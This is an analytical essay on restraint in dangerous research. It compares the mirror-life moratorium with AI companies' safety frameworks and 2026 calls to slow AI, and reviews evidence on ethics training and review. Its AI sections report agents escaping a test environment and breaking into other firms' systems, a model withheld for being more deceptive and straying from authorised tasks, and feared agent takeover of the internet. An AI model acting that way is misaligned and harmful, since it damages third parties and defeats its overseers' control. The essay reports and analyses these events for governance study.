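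Fady proposes starting with a worldwide moratorium on research explicitly meant to bring mirror cells closer. Most scientists could probably accept this, since almost none of them would have to stop their work. But it would not cover the ordinary chemistry and cell biology that are more likely to lead to mirror life. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported a synthetic cell that could grow and divide for a few generations. The cell is made from ordinary rather than mirror-image molecules and is not fully alive, but it shows that synthetic cell research is advancing while people debate which research to restrict.

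#### The position in late 2026

In July 2026, according to BBC Science Focus, no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still gave the estimate of 10 to 30 years. A scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General had called in March for clear red lines, and UNESCO's bioethics committee wanted a precautionary global moratorium. A further meeting took place in Singapore at the end of September. But The Straits Times reported that there was no binding global ban and no agreement on where to draw the line.

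The American policy of July 2026 prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms but does not cover privately funded work. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, argues that a halt needs "something with teeth" and that funders and publishers should supply it, because scientists cannot make a career without them. The United States Government has used its power as a funder, but it only suggests that editors consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy also leaves purely computational research largely unrestricted, so someone could work on designs for mirror organisms without breaking the funding ban.

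### Five conditions for restraint

In a May 2026 column for the Indian newspaper Mint, the lawyer Rahul Matthan used mirror life to explain why AI developers had not paused in the same way. He wrote that the moratorium had held because of five conditions: the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the community was small, no country had staked its competitive position on it, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. He thought that if any of these had been missing, some scientists might still be trying to make mirror life.

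| Condition | Fission, early 1939 | Embryo editing, 2018 | Mirror life, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the harm is uncontainable | No; many physicists doubted that a bomb was practical | No; most of the harm would fall on the children and their descendants | Widespread, with some serious doubters |
| No commercial money | Largely | Largely, though not by 2025 | Yes for the organism, no for mirror molecules |
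| Small community | Yes | No | Yes for the organism, no for the work leading towards it |
| No state competing to be first | Yes, until governments took an interest | Yes | Apparently |
| Pioneers willing to stop | Only some | Most, for clinical use | Most |

The comparison supports the fifth condition best. Fission research in early 1939 had a small community, little commercial money and, at first, no competing governments, but the agreement failed because one leading laboratory would not join. Embryo editing showed that having pioneers who are willing to hold back is also not enough once the technique is easy enough for other people to use. The size of the community therefore becomes more important as a technology matures.

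The first condition seems less necessary than Matthan suggests. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA held without any such agreement, though only for a few months. A pause of decades would probably need a stronger shared belief in the danger, because researchers who had no part in the original decision would keep joining the field.

Commercial interest is already closer to mirror life than the second condition implies. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror amino acid. Oehm runs a company that works with mirror proteins, so he has a business reason to want any limit on research to permit mirror molecules, although the scientific case for permitting them is also good. Glass can imagine a future drug company promising to build mirror life safely behind perfect containment, but he considers perfect containment a myth.

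Two further conditions may explain more than any of the five. The first is that scientists give up very little by not making a mirror bacterium, since mirror molecules alone supply most of the practical benefits. By contrast, fission offered a new source of energy and a weapon that might decide a war, and embryo editing offers some couples a healthy child.

The second is that nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. The physicists of 1939 had results ready to publish, and He Jiankui had embryos in his clinic. The mirror-life scientists gave up a goal that was at least a decade away. That took honesty about their own work, but it has not yet tested whether others will comply. The UN board expects progress to make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would increase the number of people who might try. Officials are considering a rule that would let suppliers sell short pieces of mirror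 DNA but not anything resembling a whole genome. Only the suppliers would have to comply, and there are far fewer of them than there will be laboratories.

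## Whether AI developers can hold back under competition

Biologists lose very little by not making a mirror bacterium. An AI company that holds back may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival within months, and governments want their own countries' companies to lead. Far more money is also at stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 stock market listing, the largest in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

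### Early promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Elon Musk. No leading company stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

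In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect the model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Other companies joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had published about keeping their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their weights. This does not prove that they broke the promise, because a company with good security that published nothing about it would also have scored zero. But the promises were meant to reassure the public, who could not tell which of these companies had protected their weights.

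In Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of 16 companies went further. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which safeguards it will apply, or when it will stop, as its models become more capable. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. In its original form, such a framework works in four steps:

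1. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help to people with only basic scientific training who want to make chemical or biological weapons.
2. It tests new models for that ability.
3. If a model has the ability, the company must add stricter safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons and better protection against theft.
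4. Until the safeguards are good enough, the company does not release the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, does not continue developing it.

People who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could still agree on what to do if it did.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra, the first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and released it. By 11 September, customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI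 had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

The framework worked as intended, since crossing a threshold is supposed to lead to stronger safeguards, not necessarily a long halt. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests and decided the safeguards were good enough.

Testing has turned out to be harder than the companies expected. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new policy in February 2026, it said that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Where it was unsure,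 it applied the stricter safeguards. That was sensible for its own models, but a company that is unsure whether it has crossed a threshold will have trouble persuading its rivals to act.

### How the promise to stop became conditional

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The rewritten policy dropped the commitment to pause, though GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments had not made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to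 pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's two other reasons were that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped and that some of the safeguards it expected to need for later models were beyond any single company. RAND thinks its highest standard for protecting model weights is currently impossible to meet, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic says it could have made the policy's higher levels easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

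Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic must publish a list of non-binding safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. It must also publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, with outside review in some cases. The July version of the policy contains three promises that depend on what rivals do. The last row of the table describes a situation for which Anthropic makes no specific promise.

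| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival is close to one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
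| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The situation in the last row most resembles a race. The second promise is also fragile, because one careless rival is enough to cancel it. If each of five rivals independently had an 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, there would be only about a 33 per cent chance that all five had them. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival's safeguards, and rivals have commercial reasons to keep such information secret.

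The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version does not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools speed up research but other sources of progress slow enough to keep the overall pace constant. This is defensible, since the policy is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That sounds close to meeting the second test, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has met it.

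OpenAI had added a similar clause in April 2025, saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The duty to announce the change is valuable because outsiders could object, though they could not overrule the company. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, much of which dated from 2023. In November it published separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

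Holden Karnofsky, who in 2023 backed policies that committed companies in advance to pause, now works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. He concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that employees had never described the promise as conditional on other companies, and called the change "massive". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider all such promises worthless.

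Anthropic's reasoning is sound if careless rivals would take over while it paused. It was also more honest to change the policy openly, before reaching the higher thresholds, than to ignore it afterwards. But the critics are right that the change made Anthropic's promise to stop less useful to other companies and governments, because they cannot plan around a promise that Anthropic may withdraw when it becomes hard to keep.

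### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

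The open letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but it too placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

OpenAI had already announced in August that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports.

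Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. The following weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, although in January he had said that even a substantial slowdown was untenable.

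Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what large groups of AI agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

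- Each leading company gives independent evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This needs help from governments, because some kinds of agreement between competitors could be illegal.
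- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with due attention to how hard it is to check compliance.

Amodei also said a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compared studying them to make later models safe to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought researchers now had models worth studying and could use an extra year or two well.

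This is a reasonable argument about technical research, although Karnofsky thought in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models. It applies much less to institutions, because nobody needed a powerful model to train evaluators or draft a law on audits, both of which Amodei now wants quickly. He had partly answered this objection in an essay published in June, which said that before AI had radical effects, most policymakers would not listen and it was difficult to know which policies to design. He may be right that a pause would have achieved little politically, but the companies could have given evaluators access without waiting for Congress.

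Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and observed that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. A leading company may propose a speed limit partly because it expects to stay ahead under one. The proposal could still be right, but that possible motive is a good reason for someone else to set the limit.

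At the end of September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Bengio urged employees who cared about safety to leave the frontier companies.

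On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises them as follows:

- Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
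- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Amodei still opposed a general pause, because he thought authoritarian states might get ahead and believed companies could build AI safely. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Rich companies could afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than newcomers could. But companies seeking favourable rules usually want protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws, and Amodei argued against both. His plan would also let officials block Anthropic's own models. The charge seems strongest against the plan's unwritten details, such as how small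 a company must be to escape the rules.

Representative Greg Casar objected to the essay from the other side, saying that blog posts were nice but laws were better. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

### Words and costly acts

A company that signs a letter asking the government to prepare a brake gives up nothing until somebody uses the brake. Altman and Musk also gave up nothing by supporting Amodei. In September, OpenAI called for international standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, but it also listed building an automated AI researcher among its main goals. The two aims were not strictly contradictory, because OpenAI planned to use that system to work on alignment and to keep people involved, but automated research is the main reason Amodei gave for slowing down.

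Some AI developers have made substantial sacrifices to hold back. OpenAI gave up training time and withheld a finished model, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. Anthropic delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It says it will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with progress in January.

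These acts show that some restraint is possible under competition, but the delays so far have been short. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is between 6 and 12 per cent of that. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic has continued, which will recover some of the lost time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. This period could grow, but it is now at most a quarter of the wait Amodei suggested for a law. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved model in November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned.

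Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much a pause hurts a developer. Chips that are not training a new model can serve customers, and in September OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it turned away subscribers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay, cited a suspension of the company's most advanced training as a choice that had hurt it competitively. OpenAI had made that choice without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

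OpenAI wants shared standards, with capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that the company's published figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and that the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

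Evaluators inside the companies could supply some of the missing evidence. Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. But Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator with partial access can still catch a company breaking a specific promise if the company agreed to show the relevant records, but will find it much harder to notice a problem that nobody thought to make a promise about.

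### Staying in a company or leaving it

Amodei argues that careful people should keep building AI because the danger depends on how people build it. He also thinks they can improve other companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few explanations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

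People who stay can also see and report problems that outsiders cannot. Anthropic's policy allows staff to report suspected breaches anonymously, including to someone other than the officer in charge of the policy, and commits the company not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. The biologists who knew about the insulin breach in 1977 had no comparable channel. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, yet he remains at the company and considers its current models low-risk. Someone with that view who can find a fault in a model before its release may well do more good by staying at the company than by leaving.

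The first argument for safety researchers to leave AI companies is that these companies speed up the race. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic builds ever more powerful AI to lead on safety, which pushes other companies to race on both capability and safety. If even the best safety practices are badly inadequate, spreading them does not make up for the faster race. Safety researchers who stay may also make a dangerous company look responsible, and their work helps it sell its products.

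Amodei's story about recruits can also support the case for leaving. If companies respond when a candidate turns them down and explains why, they should respond when an experienced researcher resigns and does the same. Losing a researcher who is hard to replace also slows the company down.

A single departure probably does little, as Joseph Rotblat found when he left Los Alamos. Researchers leaving one at a time can even make a company less careful. If 30 of its 100 researchers would refuse to start a dangerous training run, the company might be unable to go ahead. If 25 of those 30 have already left and the company has hired less worried people in their place, it can manage without the other five. This is a good argument for coordinated action, but only if those who stay would actually refuse, which Rotblat's colleagues did not do.

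Staying at an AI developer seems easier to justify for someone who can stop or expose a dangerous project than for someone who mainly makes models more capable. Either would do well to decide beforehand what would make them leave. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out.

### Which conditions for restraint AI meets

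AI fails two of Rahul Matthan's five conditions for restraint, because companies are investing heavily in it and states are competing to lead. But the most advanced models come from a small number of companies, since training them takes enormous numbers of chips, so an agreement would need few signatures. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model weights or learns to train similar models cheaply.

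The other two conditions are met in part. The heads of rival companies now agree that the danger is serious, but Amodei thinks careful developers can contain it. Most of the biologists who oppose mirror life think nobody could contain a mirror bacterium. The pioneers of AI are willing to slow down for a while, but hardly any are willing to stop. They would also have to give up much more than the biologists did, because their products already exist and many people depend on them.

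Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all held back. Their position might be less bleak than that if each would prefer to hold back as long as it could trust the others to do the same.

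Let *G* be how much a company gains by holding back instead of racing when its rivals hold back, and let *L* be how much it loses by holding back instead of racing when they race. If *q* is the probability that the rivals hold back, the company should hold back only if *q* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *G*). With a *G* of 2 and an *L* of 6, it must be more than 75 per cent sure that they will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma *G* is negative, so the company should race even if it is certain that its rivals will hold back.

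Evaluators can make companies more confident in one another, but this helps only if *G* is positive. A law can change *G* and *L*. If a fine cut the payoff from racing by 4 units, *G* would rise to 6 and *L* would fall to 2, and a company would need to be only 25 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. The same fine could make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma where *G* had been −2. Amodei says that only a law can ensure that every company complies.

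Such a law has public support. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November elections, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if they all voted for a bill, an override would need 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin expects narrower measures to pass more easily, such as whistleblower protections and a duty to report incidents to Congress.

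An American law would still leave companies in other countries free to continue. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each government learn of an accident in the other country, but it does not require either to slow down.

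## Whether training and ethics review change what researchers do

Laws, agreements and company policies on dangerous research rely on people in the laboratory to notice problems and be willing to act on them. Universities, funders and conferences try to encourage this by teaching researchers about ethics and reviewing their projects.

Whether training works depends on whether one measures knowledge, opinions, or behavior. A biologist can know that she must report an unexpected result, agree with the rule, and still keep quiet because a report would halt her project. Most studies measure only knowledge or opinions, because a questionnaire at the end of a course costs less than following researchers back into their laboratories.

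### Courses in research ethics

After several serious cases of misconduct, NIH and other American institutions began to require research-ethics training in the early 1990s. The courses mostly cover authorship, data handling, the treatment of human and animal subjects, and relations between supervisors and students. These are largely role responsibilities, so a researcher could master the course without considering whether her work might harm outsiders.

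In *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009), Antes, Murphy and colleagues combined 26 evaluations of ethics training programmes and found a modest overall benefit. In 2017 Logan Watts and colleagues combined 66 such studies and found that the benefit varied greatly with the kind of test participants took.

| What the test measured | Average effect, in standard deviations | Share of untrained people the average participant would outscore |
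|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.78 | 78% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.39 | 65% |
| Moral judgement | 0.25 | 60% |

The last column converts the effects into percentages, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A course with no effect would show 50 per cent.

Knowledge tests can be very easy. One asked participants to pick the item on a list that does not count as a contribution to a paper. A common test of moral judgement is harder because it presents several dilemmas and checks whether people consistently put principles ahead of self-interest or obedience to the law. That ability usually takes a long time to develop.

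Watts and colleagues also found that courses of under eight hours had larger effects than courses of 16 hours or more (0.61 against 0.39). But the short courses may have looked better because more of them tested knowledge. When results from 30 studies of research-integrity courses were pooled, and knowledge and judgement were analysed separately, course length made no clear difference to either.

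In the same pooled results, courses worked better when participants imagined how they would personally deal with a problem in their own research, including the emotions and pressures involved. Detached discussion of cases, which many teachers consider the best method, worked less well. Applying written rules helped participants learn them but did not improve their judgement, possibly because people who already have the official answer stop trying to work one out.

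Hardly any of this evidence concerns what participants did afterwards. Even the results that reviewers class as "behaviour" include what people planned to do and how confident they felt about doing it. Confidence is a poor measure of what people do, because some training has left them overconfident in their ability to handle ethical problems, according to *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers’ use of questionable research practices*. That study gave 201 researchers a short writing exercise and compared a version meant to discourage questionable practices with a neutral one. The first version did not make researchers less willing to use the practices, and it seemed to encourage some of them to rationalise.

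Greene and colleagues surveyed biologists in 2022 and found that far more of them had received training on accidents than on dangerous information, yet they met their own standards about equally often for both risks. This is only a hint that training makes little difference, because the groups were small and the risks differ.

A class can sometimes change conduct. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* cites two randomised trials in which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues taught students about the ethics of eating meat and then looked at what they bought. The first trial involved 1,332 students and used receipts from campus restaurants. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52 per cent among those who had discussed charity instead. The second trial found a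 similar effect.

A student gives up very little by choosing a vegetarian lunch, whereas a researcher who drops an experiment may lose a publication or a job. The trials are still a good model for studying research ethics training, because they had a control group and recorded what people did. A university could randomly assign laboratories to a biosecurity course and count how many unexpected results each one reported over the following years, but nobody appears to have done this.

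### What engineering students learn outside the ethics class

Students also pick up values from the rest of their degree. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech used surveys that followed 326 engineering students from their first year to graduation, and some of them into work. The students attended MIT, Olin College, Smith College and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to *Trained to Disengage*, an earlier paper from the project.

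The students rated the importance of their professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. They also answered questions about their social consciousness. On average, they were less committed to public welfare when they left university than when they arrived, and those who took engineering jobs did not regain their interest. The students thought their programmes treated ethical and social issues as less central than technical skills.

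Cech told IEEE Spectrum she suspects that a single ethics course makes matters worse if teachers set it apart from what students see as the "real" engineering (*Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*). That is plausible, since students can tell from the timetable and exams what their teachers consider important.

Other explanations are possible. *Disengaging or Disappearing* asks whether engineering loses its most socially motivated students. If it does, the profession has fewer of them, but their departure would not make the remaining students change their answers. A greater weakness in Cech's study is that it followed only engineers, since students of history or medicine may also become less idealistic as graduation and the need for a salary approach. The study measured stated beliefs, and nobody has checked whether the graduates who lost interest went on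 to design less safe products.

### Review as a condition of funding

American universities have institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in experiments. But under federal rules, these boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", as Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* points out. A board can therefore require a consent form for a survey, but it is not supposed to consider whether an AI system could help someone design a poison.

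In 2020 Stanford began a second kind of review for grants from its AI institute. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

1. Applicants write a statement of at least a page about the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also explain how they will reduce those risks.
2. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their scientific merit, and sends only those to the ethics panel.
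3. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal, score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals.
4. The panel either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond to its comments, which can take several rounds.
5. The institute releases the money only after the review is complete, though it keeps the final decision.

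The organisers added the second half of the statement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. Asking for a plan makes the risk harder to dismiss.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six of the large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually recommended all 41. For 26 of the small proposals, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

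Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the small projects and received responses from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who responded, 58 per cent said that the review had influenced their project's design. With so few responses, the true figure could plausibly be between 37 and 77 per cent. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37 per cent of those whose proposals had passed first time would do so only if it were compulsory. Many of them would probably have skipped a voluntary review.

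Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change they had made because of the review. One engineering team, working on sensors in buildings, was considering reorganising its whole project around privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five said it had changed nothing, and one said the panel's concerns might have led to changes if the team had not already collected its data.

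These are researchers' reports of their own conduct, which are better evidence than their opinions about ethics but weaker than a record of what they did. Bernstein and colleagues had no measure of how the researchers had behaved before, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The evaluation also did not check whether researchers kept their promises, though some would be easy to check. For example, one team developing stress sensors for workplaces promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper it published.

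Stanford HAI (2024), the AI institute that funds the grants, reports that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. In one later case, closer to dangerous research, a team wanted to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals were toxic. While writing its statement, the team realised from examples in the instructions that someone could use the algorithm to find poisons. It proposed publicising the tool's intended uses and monitoring how people used it. The panel asked for more, so the team consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. The team then returned to the panel voluntarily, which led the organisers to write a framework on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

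The team noticed the danger because it had to fill in a form before starting, and it then did more than the form required. The people who run the review gave this account, and they do not say what happened to the algorithm. The case is still a good example of how a modest requirement can lead to a serious inquiry, at least among researchers willing to make one.

### Review at the point of publication

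Most AI researchers never apply for a Stanford grant, but many want to publish at the same few conferences. In 2020 one of the largest, NeurIPS, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) notes that the conference gave little guidance on how to write one. It did tell researchers submitting theoretical work what they could write if they foresaw no impact on society.

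*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements from the accepted papers. These show, at most, the attitudes toward harm that researchers were prepared to state. The experiments in each paper were already finished when its statement was written, and the collection can't show whether writing one affected anyone's next project.

The conference's programme chairs reported that they sent only 13 papers to ethics advisers that year, rejecting four of them and accepting seven on conditions. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist for authors that covers possible harms as well as matters such as reproducibility. It also published ethics guidelines for reviewers and authors. The checklist was still in use in 2026.

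Another conference, ICLR, lets reviewers tick a box to flag a paper for ethical concerns, and it publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, used these records to study researchers' conduct directly. They found 2,498 flagged papers, of which 1,857 had been withdrawn or rejected. They then searched for later public versions, matched 446 by hand, and compared each concern with the corresponding part of the new paper.

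Of these papers, 217 showed no change related to the concern. Another 153 showed mainly changes in wording, such as an added paragraph on limitations. Only 76, or 17 per cent, showed a change in methods or procedures, such as removing people's names from the data, adding a safety test or restricting access to a model.

In the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read in full, authors often made partial concessions in their replies, while reviewers could still raise their scores, but left those concessions out of the next version. Only three authors agreed to an interview. One said that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared the process to tossing a coin.

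The 17 per cent figure is only a rough measure of what ethics flags achieve. It may be too low, because it leaves out accepted papers and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. It may also be too high, since authors can change a method for reasons unrelated to the flag. Some flags will have been mistaken or will have required only a clearer explanation, and in those cases it was reasonable to leave the method alone. Even so, this is the best evidence available on whether review changes AI research, because the researchers looked at what authors did after review ended.

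The figures of 58 per cent at Stanford and 17 per cent at ICLR do not show how much better one system works than the other, because one comes from self-reports and the other from comparing papers. But Stanford's review has two clear advantages. It takes place before researchers collect data and run experiments, and they cannot get the money by trying a different panel. At a conference, authors who dislike a reviewer's objection can submit the paper elsewhere, where it may not be raised again.

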